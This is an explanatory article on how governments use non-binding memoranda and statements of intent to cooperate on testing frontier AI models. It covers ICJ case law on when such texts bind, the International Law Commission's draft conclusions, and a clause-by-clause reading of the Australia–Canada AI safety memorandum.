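# Memoranda of intent in international cooperation on AI safety testing standards

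## What is a memorandum of intent, and why do governments use it for AI testing?

A memorandum of intent is a document in which governments or their agencies state what they intend to do together without taking on a legal duty to do it. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, a guidance note from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, similarly describes such an instrument as a political commitment that does not of its own force create legal rights or obligations. A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Diplomats call a treaty's signatories "parties" and usually call those of a non-binding document "participants".

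Such documents are routine. *Germany directs attention to questions surrounding non-legally binding international agreements* (Talmon, 2021) quotes the legal adviser to the German Foreign Office, who estimated that Germany produced about 15 a month, on subjects ranging from migration to a handball project. Since 2024, governments have also used them to plan which tests of the most advanced AI systems to run together, what to tell each other about the results, and how far to align their methods.

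### One kind of document, several titles

No government appears to have given an AI testing document the exact title "memorandum of intent". English-language web and news searches up to December 2026 found no such document between governments, though they could easily have missed an unpublished text or one in another language. The title is used in other fields. The International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Memorandum of Intent* (2016), an entry in a University of Oregon treaty catalogue, classes it as a type of memorandum of understanding and places it in the catalogue's non-binding group. The legal dictionary definition in InforMEA's *Memorandum of Understanding* likewise treats a memorandum of understanding and a letter of intent as the same thing.

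Governments that cooperate on AI have chosen other titles. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union chose "statement of intent". The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expresses their "shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" exchanging tests or creating them jointly.

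Seven weeks earlier, on 1 April 2024, the British and American governments had used the title "memorandum of understanding" (MoU), the most common one for a non-binding document. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing models and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

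The UK and Ukraine chose the term "joint declaration of intent" in August 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), the two leaders plan to develop AI-enabled armed forces together. Their plan includes "joint assurance", which roughly means checking that a system is safe and does what its makers promise. This is a defence document and has little to do with testing general-purpose models for safety, but legally it belongs with the other two. The leaders disclaim any legally binding obligation at the end, although the treaty term "Party" appears at one point where "Participant" would be normal.

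The statement that British and Norwegian ministers signed on 12 November 2026 is closer in subject. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they commit to explore, among other things, sharing best practice on AI security, testing and evaluation between the UK's institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration of intent on AI in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has announced another with the Philippines. Singapore has used two other titles for its agreements. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024) describes a "memorandum of cooperation" with the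 UK, and EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety* describes an "administrative arrangement" with the European Commission.

A single document can have two titles. In August 2020 Germany's economy ministry signed a "Joint Declaration of Intent" on energy with Ukraine and then, in an English press release, called it a "Memorandum of Understanding", as Talmon points out. German officials normally avoid "MoU" because some states use it for binding texts, but many of their partners consider a declaration of intent lesser than an MoU. The United States is among the states that use the term for binding texts. In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs warns that the country has entered into MoUs it considers binding. Readers therefore have to judge whether a document is binding by its text rather than its title.

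### What governments test, and who does the testing

Most of this cooperation concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or those close to them. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, explained the term in 2024 as covering next-generation models that at least match the most advanced existing ones. Because the threshold rises as models improve, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does, and a memorandum about "frontier AI" covers new systems without amendment.

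An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluator might check whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, whether it tends to take forbidden shortcuts when working unsupervised, or whether a persistent user can persuade it to bypass its safeguards. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, so a tester can run the same items on several models and compare them. Other evaluations have no fixed items. In red-teaming, for instance, people attack a model in whatever way they think might work.

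Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to the public. It lets a government learn of a danger while the developer can still fix it, but it requires access that only the developer can give. In the United States, that access rests on agreements with companies. The government's testers are part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the memoranda described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give them access to major new models before and after release. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by May 2026 the testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public, and that developers frequently gave them versions with the safeguards stripped back. These memoranda are between a government and a company, so they differ from the documents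 of the same name that governments sign with each other.

The testers are mostly AI safety institutes, a general name for government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Several of them no longer have "safety" in their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (still AISI), and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US center's mandate is to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is also abbreviated CAISI.

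Their joint forum, which ten members launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also changed its name. In December 2025 the members confirmed the new one, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The list includes Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul statement, but covers Germany and Italy, which had signed it individually, only through the EU.

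### The Bletchley agreement and the three meanings of "standard"

The plan for governments to test frontier models together dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the EU met there with ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The meeting produced a statement by the British chair, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), rather than a signed agreement. The statement records what the participants acknowledged and planned.

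Governments and developers at the summit accepted that frontier models should be tested before and after deployment, especially for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Developers remained responsible for their own safety testing. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that models from their own countries were evaluated externally, and they planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the models would be used. The British government launched its AI safety institute at the summit, and the institute's first deadline was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, some of which would be deployed in 2024.

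The governments also planned to "work towards shared methodologies on testing and develop in due course shared standards". Starting with methodologies is sensible. Officials use the word "standard", however, for three quite different products.

One kind of testing standard is a method that testers share. Two institutes agree on the tasks, settings and scoring, and each can then run the test in its own country. The UK–US plan for common methodologies, infrastructures and processes is an example. The institutes do not have to publish the method, which helps when test items involve weapons or hacking.

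Anyone can use published guidance. The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members wrote the document to support third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models they did not build. Such guidance covers how to choose a benchmark or keep proper logs. No certificate depends on following it, though an evaluator who ignores it may produce worse work.

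Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish formal standards, sometimes jointly. Where a standard sets out requirements, an independent assessor can certify that a company or laboratory meets them. Certification can then lead to mutual recognition, in which one country accepts test results or certificates from another. In October 2026, British and Canadian ministers set out a plan to collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of appropriate security practices (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The two countries are still a long way from having a certificate that both accept.

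A testing standard in any of these senses specifies how to measure something, but not which result is too dangerous for release. Two governments can agree completely on a test of hacking ability and still disagree about what score should block a model's release.

### Why governments want to test together

A developer can release a model in one country and have users in most others within hours. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), signed by leaders and company heads, starts from the premise that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Under the Bletchley arrangement, if the government of the developer's home country does the testing, every other country where people use the model depends on what that government chooses to share.

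The alternative is for each government to do its own testing, and few have the resources to do that thoroughly. Evaluations take specialist staff, computing power and access to the model, and France's institute has published advice on what to put first when these are limited. Developers also have reason to dislike repeated testing, since each extra tester may make different demands. Cameron and her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies welcomed the UK–US memorandum on these grounds in 2024, arguing that companies operating internationally want consistent rules and standards. Lawyers who advise such companies can be expected to argue this, but consistency also matters to a government that wants a developer's cooperation before release.

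Repeating a test can be useful because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, and because a model's safeguards may work differently in different languages, as Network members note in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But a second test helps only if someone can compare it with the first, and small differences in procedure can make the comparison invalid. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing each task in a hacking benchmark. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a score of about 20%. Another institute that allows five attempts, and counts the task as done if any of them succeeds, will record about 67%, since the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵. A government that had set its limit at 50% would find the model below the limit in one report and above it in the other.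 This is why the Network's guidance covers details such as the settings for generating answers and the criteria for scoring them.

None of this requires a treaty. Talmon explains that non-binding documents are easier to agree on, need no parliamentary approval and leave governments free to choose their form. A single ministry or a subordinate authority can sign one. These advantages matter especially for AI testing, where the methods are unsettled and the institutions very new. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) shows that Australia signed an MoU with the UK while its own institute was still being set up. The Australian Government had announced a similar MoU with Canada before that institute existed. It would have been odd to write detailed legal duties for a body with no track record.

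The drawback is that a participant can change course without breaking the law. Talmon warns that such documents may raise false expectations, and the UK–US partnership is an example. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK's institute before release and then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October 2026, which Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

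### Timeline, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Governments and companies at Bletchley Park back joint work on testing | UK government |
| 1 April 2024 | The UK and US agree a memorandum of understanding on AI safety | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU adopt the Seoul Statement of Intent | UK government |
| November 2024 | The Network begins work | NIST |
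| December 2025 | The Network drops "AI Safety Institutes" from its name | UK government |
| July 2026 | The Network completes its first best-practice guidance | AISI |
| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports the US reversal on British pre-deployment testing | The Straits Times |
| 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

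## How does a memorandum of intent differ from a binding agreement?

The difference is whether the governments meant to bind themselves under international law. Article 2(1)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several and "whatever its particular designation". Governments can therefore make a treaty through an exchange of letters or the minutes of a meeting, sometimes without one of them realizing it.

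Lawyers treat intention as the deciding test, although the definition does not mention it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, thought the words "governed by international law" already covered it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, said more explicitly that an intention to be legally bound is "necessary for an instrument to constitute a treaty" (quoted in Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a law firm's note on the case). Where governments have not stated their intention, a reader has to infer it from the text and the circumstances in which they wrote it.

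### Treaty wording and memorandum wording

Officials who do not want a treaty avoid the vocabulary of treaties. The Inner Temple Library, a law library in London, tells researchers that British memoranda of understanding use different terminology from treaties, and the UK government has published a guide to its practice, *Treaties and MOUs* (2022). These are the usual British pairs:

| Treaty | Non-binding document |
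|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree, undertake | decide, intend |
| agreement | arrangement, understanding |
| party | participant |
| obligation | commitment |
| article | paragraph |
| enter into force | come into effect |
| equally authentic (of two language versions) | equally valid |

Treaty lawyers on both sides read "shall" as binding and "will" as non-binding, although the two words mean almost the same thing in everyday English. A lawyer who finds "will", "participant" and "come into effect" throughout a document can be fairly sure that its drafters chose these non-binding terms on purpose. One stray treaty word, like the "Party" in the UK–Ukraine declaration of August 2026, is much weaker evidence of what the drafters intended. Cautious drafters also add a sentence that disclaims any legal obligation.

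### How the International Court of Justice has read doubtful documents

Documents are harder to classify when their drafters were less careful or later disagreed about whether they had made a binding agreement. Three such documents came before the Court, in each case because one government wanted to use the document to bring or stop a lawsuit.

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, which both claimed parts of the Aegean seabed, met in Brussels. They gave the press a joint communiqué, neither signed nor initialled, recording their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve the seabed question. Greece sued the following year and relied partly on the communiqué. Turkey answered that a communiqué is not an agreement, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it.

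The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being an international agreement, so instead of deciding the matter on form, it looked to "its actual terms and to the particular circumstances" of its drafting. The circumstances counted against Greece. In February 1975 Turkey had welcomed the idea of going to the Court, but jointly and after talks on the terms. At a meeting in Rome twelve days before the communiqué, the Greek delegation produced a draft of the special agreement needed for a joint case, and the Turkish delegation was not ready to discuss it. In Brussels the prime ministers also brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which would have been odd if they had just agreed that either side could sue at once. Even afterwards, Greek diplomats described drafting a special agreement as "necessary".

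The Court found, by 12 votes to 2, that it had no jurisdiction. It held only that the prime ministers had not agreed to let one side bring the case alone, and it expressly left open what else the communiqué might imply.

Bahrain made a similar argument 16 years later and lost. Bahrain and Qatar disputed some islands, shoals and a sea boundary, and the King of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. Under these minutes, the Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the matter might go to the Court under wording that Bahrain had proposed and Qatar now accepted. Qatar filed its case in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations and that the signatories had never intended to conclude an agreement.

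In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to 1 that minutes signed by the two countries' foreign ministers were an international agreement. The minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments to which the two governments had consented. The judges saw no need to ask what either minister had intended. The test still depends on intention, but the intention that counts is the one a reader can find in the document and its setting, so a minister who signs a list of commitments cannot escape them by later explaining what he meant.

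The document in the third case was titled "Memorandum of Understanding". Kenya and Somalia had until 13 May 2009 to submit information to a UN commission if they wanted to extend their rights to the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles. Because their claims overlapped, the commission would not examine either submission without the other country's consent. Five weeks before the deadline, a Kenyan and a Somali minister signed the memorandum, in which each side gave that consent. Somalia's parliament rejected it in August. When Somalia took Kenya to court over the boundary in 2014, Kenya argued that the memorandum already committed both countries to settle it by negotiation instead, after the commission had finished.

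In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the International Court of Justice first considered whether the memorandum was a treaty. Neither country had joined the Vienna Convention, so the judges applied customary international law, which defines a treaty in the same way. They found that the memorandum was a valid treaty. It was to "enter into force upon its signature", which is treaty language, and the Somali minister had authority to sign it. Kenya had registered it with the UN as a treaty, and Somalia had taken almost five years to protest. The parliamentary vote did not help Somalia because, as Chan (2018) explains in *The ICJ's Judgement in Somalia v. Kenya and its Implications*, the entry-into-force clause made ratification unnecessary.

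A document can be fully binding yet require very little, which is why Kenya still lost on its main point. The full text, reproduced in the judgment of the International Court of Justice (2017), provides that the boundary "shall be agreed between the two coastal States" after the commission's recommendations. The judges read this in light of the law of the sea and held that it obliged the two governments to negotiate in good faith, but not to reach agreement, wait for the commission or stay out of court.

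Conversely, a document with a formal title may have no legal force. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to 1 that a text called a "Convention" was not a treaty with the force of law between the two countries. Gabon had relied on the text, which concerned their land and sea borders, but could produce only copies of it. Equatorial Guinea argued that the circumstances in which the text arose, and both countries' later conduct, showed that neither had meant to be bound.

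These rulings are reassuring for governments that sign AI testing documents. The Seoul statement of 2024 is tentatively worded and seems to contain neither a list of commitments like the one in the Doha minutes nor an entry-into-force clause like Kenya's.

### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

The Commission began work on non-binding agreements in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions in 2026. The conclusions are meant to clarify the law for people who draft such documents, and are not themselves binding. Members debated the name of the topic at length because many governments reserve the word "agreement" for treaties. The Commission has kept the word for now and uses the term "non-legally binding international agreements".

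In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Santalova reproduces wording under which an agreement is binding only if its participants intend to be legally bound. Santalova, who assisted the International Law Commission's Russian member, explains that the drafters changed "any intention" to "an intention" to make clear that the intention must be shared. If one government thought it was signing a treaty and the other did not, there may be no shared intention. Where the text has no express statement on this point, a reader weighs all the evidence together, case by case.

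The draft conclusion on disclaimers is the most useful one for AI memoranda. Mathias Forteau, the French lawyer who leads the project, had proposed that an express statement on whether an agreement is binding should be "sufficient" to establish the participants' intention. The Commission limited the rule to statements that an agreement is not binding, and weakened "sufficient" to "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that it did so because other provisions might contradict the disclaimer. Members discussed the example of a text that disclaims legal force but also contains a clause on settling disputes. Fife also notes that different states may attach different meanings to the same term. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption that the text is not binding, and others opposed this.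 Several members added that a missing disclaimer should not be taken to mean that a text is binding.

The draft conclusions cover agreements that ministries, agencies and regional governments make, as well as those between states. That matters for AI safety institutes, which are usually part of a ministry or a subordinate agency and sometimes deal directly with their foreign counterparts.

The project is some way from finished. The International Law Commission issued its 2026 report on 14 September, and government lawyers debated it in the UN Sixth Committee from 26 to 28 October. In 2027, Forteau is due to propose a list of indicators for judging whether a document is binding when it does not expressly say. He also plans draft conclusions on the legal effects that non-binding agreements may still have.

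### What changes in practice

A binding agreement usually takes longer to conclude than a memorandum of intent, because most governments need domestic approval before they can commit the state. Before ratifying a treaty, British ministers lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate for a formal treaty, although presidents conclude most of the country's binding agreements in other ways. A memorandum of intent needs neither procedure, so two AI institutes can revise theirs whenever their methods change.

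Memoranda are also less likely than treaties to be published. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, states must register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. British officials arrange registration and domestic publication, according to *UK Treaties*, a government guidance page. The Inner Temple Library notes that Britain does not register its memoranda of understanding or routinely publish them, and that some may not reach the National Archives for many years. Ministers can choose to publish a memorandum, and with AI they have often published the text or at least a summary. When they do neither, nobody outside government can check whether the participants did what they planned.

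The United States has narrowed the gap in congressional oversight between binding agreements and non-binding instruments such as memoranda of intent. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone through the Senate. Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and since September 2023 the duty has also covered some non-binding instruments. The State Department must report an instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. Instruments made by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. A broad political memorandum on frontier AI could well meet the foreign policy test. A technical arrangement on how two institutes score a benchmark probably would not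 have to be reported unless a committee's chair or senior minority member asked for it. Reporting informs Congress of the document but does not make it binding.

A memorandum of intent and a binding agreement differ most in what happens when a participant doesn't keep to them. A state that breaks a treaty is responsible under international law and must stop the breach and repair the damage. After a serious breach, the other party may also suspend or end the treaty. The injured state can take the dispute to an international court only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. If a participant abandons a memorandum of intent, the others can only complain, reduce their own cooperation or trust it less next time.

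Britain and Rwanda used both kinds of document for the same policy. In April 2022, they set out a plan to send asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda in a memorandum of understanding that was expressly non-binding. They later replaced it with a treaty with financial arrangements and an arbitration clause. After a new British government cancelled the scheme, Rwanda used that clause to claim at least £60 million, which it could not have done under the memorandum.

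Rwanda lost the case in May 2026. Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal* reports that a majority of the three arbitrators found that Rwanda had agreed, in diplomatic notes of November 2024, to forgo the remaining payments. The third arbitrator's *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* (Abdel Wahab, 2026) examines the notes under the Vienna Convention's rule on treaties made by exchanging documents. The case is a warning about informal documents, because two governments with experienced lawyers spent more than a year in a dispute that depended on the legal effect of a few short notes.

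Leaving a treaty also takes longer than leaving a memorandum. Most treaties contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period. Without one, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires twelve months' notice. Participants in a memorandum often promise some notice as a courtesy, but they can lawfully stop the same day. A change of government can therefore cut off a testing programme's access to models between one test and the next.

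### Two binding instruments for comparison

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed that day. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment must cover the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout the system's life and be documented in writing. The measures must also require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after any significant modification.

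"Where appropriate" gives each government wide discretion, and the convention contains no test method, threshold or testing body. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, parties must address the risks but may choose how. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. For a government worried that a model could help hackers or weapons makers, the convention is therefore less specific than many memoranda.

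Signing the convention does not by itself create these duties. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and a year after the signing ceremony it still lacked the required ratifications. Until they ratify, signatories have only the general duty not to defeat its purpose. The Seoul statement, by contrast, could be used from the day leaders adopted it.

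Trade negotiators have produced binding texts that are far more precise. In a 1998 mutual recognition agreement, the European Community and the United States committed to accept certain test results from each other's laboratories. Neither side had to change its product rules. An American laboratory could test telecoms equipment against the European rules, and the European authorities had to accept the result, so the manufacturer did not need a second round of testing. Each government designated the laboratories it considered competent, and a joint committee supervised the arrangement.

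Such an agreement depends on written requirements that a product either meets or fails, and on laboratories that both sides trust to check them. Frontier AI has no such requirements yet, and the institutes are still working out how to make their results comparable. Even in the 1998 agreement, a legal duty was not enough to make the part on electrical safety work. The American workplace safety regulator insisted on its own procedure for approving laboratories, and the Europeans eventually suspended that part. If governments had signed a binding recognition agreement for AI tests in 2024, they would have committed themselves to accepting results from methods that nobody had yet validated.

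### Can a non-binding document still have legal effects?

Lawyers disagree about whether a memorandum of intent, though not binding in itself, can have legal consequences indirectly. The International Law Commission's definition allows for this, since it covers agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations. Forteau wrote in his first report for the Commission that a non-binding agreement may still produce some legal effect. Santalova recalls that during the 2026 debate, some members found the idea of "legal implications" of a non-binding text paradoxical, while others replied that such texts do not exist in a legal vacuum.

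The most ambitious argument rests on estoppel. Under this principle, a state that has clearly led another to believe something may not go back on it once the other has relied on it and would suffer as a result. Suppose one institute hires staff and buys computing capacity because its partner has promised early access to new models, and it loses money when the partner withdraws that access. If estoppel applied, the partner might be legally unable to withdraw the access even though the memorandum itself did not bind it.

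The case law offers little support for this argument. Bolivia made it in 2018, when it told the International Court of Justice that decades of Chilean declarations and diplomatic exchanges obliged Chile to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific. The judges found that Chile had expressed a willingness to negotiate without accepting a duty to do so, and that Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its detriment in reliance on Chile. An AI institute would also struggle to claim that it was misled into expecting a legal commitment, because its partner would have written "intends to", probably next to an express statement that the memorandum creates no such commitment.

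Good faith is an even weaker basis for finding legal duties in a memorandum. States must carry out their legal obligations in good faith, but the Court held in 1988 that the principle is not itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. Members of the Commission were cautious about applying either principle to non-binding agreements. A practical objection is that officials would involve more lawyers and promise less if courts began to find unstated duties in memoranda.

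A non-binding text can also help to interpret a binding treaty, and this more modest effect is better established. In a dispute between Britain and the United States over charges at Heathrow airport, arbitrators decided in 1992 that a memorandum of understanding was not an independent source of legal rights and duties, but they used it as evidence of what the two countries' air services treaty meant. Fife notes that some members of the Commission likewise said an agreement does not have to be binding to count as practice relevant to interpreting a treaty.

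An AI testing memorandum is most likely to matter in law as evidence of what a binding treaty means. If the parties to the Council of Europe convention disagree about what testing is "appropriate", a method they had all adopted in a non-binding document would be relevant evidence. The document would have to reflect the agreement of the convention's parties, though, and the Network's membership does not match theirs.

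## What does a memorandum on AI testing contain, clause by clause?

Australia and Canada have published their full AI safety memorandum online, which shows what two governments put in writing when they plan to work together on AI testing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) has 15 numbered paragraphs and just over a thousand words.

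The participants are two industry departments, not the two governments as a whole or the AI safety institutes that will do the work. The signatories in the published text are senior officials, Helen Wilson for Australia and Samir Chhabra for Canada. Two of the three opening recitals reflect the departments' interests in innovation, industrial competitiveness and economic advancement.

### What the departments may do together

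Paragraph 2 lists six areas of cooperation and allows for others. Three directly concern testing. The departments may exchange information on evaluations, coordinate their work in support of internationally recognised guidelines and standards for evaluating AI, and do joint research in measurement science. The other three are AI-generated content such as deepfakes, ways to reduce the risks of advanced systems, and staff exchanges.

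The most important wording in paragraph 2 is the introduction to its list, where the participants "understand that cooperation under this memorandum may include" these areas, so nothing on the list has to happen. If the two institutes never designed a test together, neither department would have gone against paragraph 2. The item on measurement science is even weaker, because it mentions joint projects to develop testing tools and methods only as an example of what the research "could include".

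The list does not name a model, a dangerous capability to test for, or a result that would cause concern. Neither department offers the other access to unreleased models or commits to accepting the other's test results. The most concrete subject is AI-generated content. The two countries had already led work on it in the Network, according to an announcement by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Officials can describe a project more precisely once they have started it, and most of the testing work had not started.

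### The two deadlines

Paragraph 3 is firmer because it sets deadlines for what the participants "will" do. Within 30 days of the memorandum coming into effect, each department will choose the entities and officials who oversee it and send their details to the other department in writing. Within 180 days, the two departments will develop a workplan together. The workplan matters more because it should turn a list of possible subjects into projects.

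These are the only promises in the text with deadlines, so they are the only ones an outsider could show the departments had missed. Even that would be difficult, because the memorandum comes into effect on the date of the last signature, which the published version does not give. The responsible Australian ministers, Ayres and Charlton, announced in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Charlton had signed it at an AI summit in India, but the published text names the two officials as signatories. Both accounts could be right if there was more than one signing. If the last signature came on 5 March 2026, when the text went online, the deadlines were 4 April and 1 September. An earlier signature would make both deadlines earlier.

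Neither government appears to have published a workplan. Web and news searches up to early December 2026, three months after the later of the two possible deadlines, found none. The departments may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum does not require them to publish the workplan or announce that it exists. They likewise give their contact details to each other, with no requirement to publish them. A member of parliament could ask about the workplan or the contact details, and a journalist could file a freedom of information request. Without an answer, the public cannot tell whether the workplan is late or has simply not been published.

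*Australia-Canada Joint Statement* (Albanese and Carney, 2026) welcomes the AI safety memorandum and also mentions a "joint workplan" on AI. That workplan belongs to a technology partnership between Australia, Canada and India and is separate from the memorandum's own.

Australia was still setting up its institute in late May, so it probably had to choose its contact point before the institute was ready. The two sides then had perhaps three months to plan joint work with a fully operating partner.

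### Information, ownership and money

Much of the text deals with what the departments may tell each other. Paragraph 5 allows them to exchange information but "does not authorise" sharing anything with a government security classification. This is a serious limit for AI testing, because a government might classify a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

The clause does not forbid the two countries from sharing such a finding by another route. In October 2026, British and Canadian ministers planned to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" on AI, according to the Cabinet Office. Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, so Australia and Canada can use the same route. The memorandum covers more ordinary exchanges, such as methods and unclassified results, but does not set out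 how the two governments would handle the most alarming findings.

Paragraph 6 covers confidential material that is not classified. Each department "is expected to" keep confidential whatever the other supplies for the joint work, including what officials tell each other in conversation. A department that intends to disclose any of this material will try to give the other reasonable notice and will warn whoever receives it that it is confidential. The exceptions resemble those in a commercial non-disclosure agreement and include material that is already public or that the receiving department can show it developed independently.

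Domestic law overrides these terms, including any law that gives the public a right to government documents. An AI developer whose secrets leaked could not rely on the memorandum, because the developer is not a participant and paragraph 6 creates no legal duty. It would need a contract with the institute it shared them with. The public also cannot see whether the departments keep to paragraph 6, since most of the evidence would be confidential.

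Under paragraph 4, the departments will deal with intellectual property, including who owns what they make together, in separate documents such as licences or research contracts. Those could be legally binding even though the memorandum is not. If the institutes wrote a set of test questions together, the rules on who could use it would probably be in an unpublished contract.

Paragraph 7 excludes personal information from the arrangement unless a project needs it, in which case each country's privacy law applies. Under paragraph 8, the departments coordinate before either releases general information about the joint work, and they credit each other in writing. The paragraph gives neither department a clear veto over publication, though coordinating could easily delay a release until the slower partner is ready.

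The memorandum provides no funding. Each department pays its own costs, and under paragraph 10 neither is expected to spend more to carry out the plan. This may limit the cooperation more than the lack of legal force, because an institute with no staff or computing power to spare can decline a joint test and still comply with the memorandum.

### Disputes, legal status and termination

The last paragraphs establish the document's legal status. Under paragraph 11, the participants resolve disputes by consultation and do not refer them to any court, tribunal or third party. In paragraph 12, a single sentence, they disclaim "any legally binding rights or obligations". The two clauses are consistent with each other, which avoids the contradiction that worried some members of the International Law Commission.

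Either department can end the memorandum by giving at least six months' written notice. This notice period protects the document much better than it protects the cooperation, because a department that lost interest could stop proposing projects and answering invitations without terminating anything. Paragraph 2 describes only what cooperation "may include". The memorandum also has no end date, scheduled review or requirement to report progress, so it could stay in effect for years after the work had stopped.

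The six-month period was not chosen with AI in mind. DFAT gives Australian officials a model memorandum, and its clauses on amendment, termination, disputes and legal status reappear here almost word for word. DFAT also checks drafts for treaty language before signature. The text that the two industry departments wrote specifically for this memorandum is mainly in paragraphs 2 and 3, which deserve most of a reader's attention.

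### The UK–Norway statement

The statement that British and Norwegian ministers signed in Oslo on 12 November 2026 is also available in full, but it contains much less that can be checked. The ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", a commitment that a single meeting between officials could fulfil.

Testing appears in the third of six areas, after computing infrastructure and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway would share best practice on cybersecurity through the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Norway's National Security Authority. They would also exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do and explore "other opportunities for practical cooperation". Naming the agencies at least lets a researcher or a member of parliament know whom to ask. But the ministers set no deadline and did not plan a joint test or a workplan.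 They "agreed to remain in regular contact" and left coordination to two ministries.

Their disclaimer is broader than the Australian–Canadian one because it expressly excludes rights and obligations "under international or domestic law". The reference to domestic law makes it harder for a company or citizen to argue in a national court that the statement created a right. Under the Cabinet Office's text, cooperation also depends on each side's "laws, policies and available resources", so a new government with a different policy could stop work without departing from what the ministers wrote.

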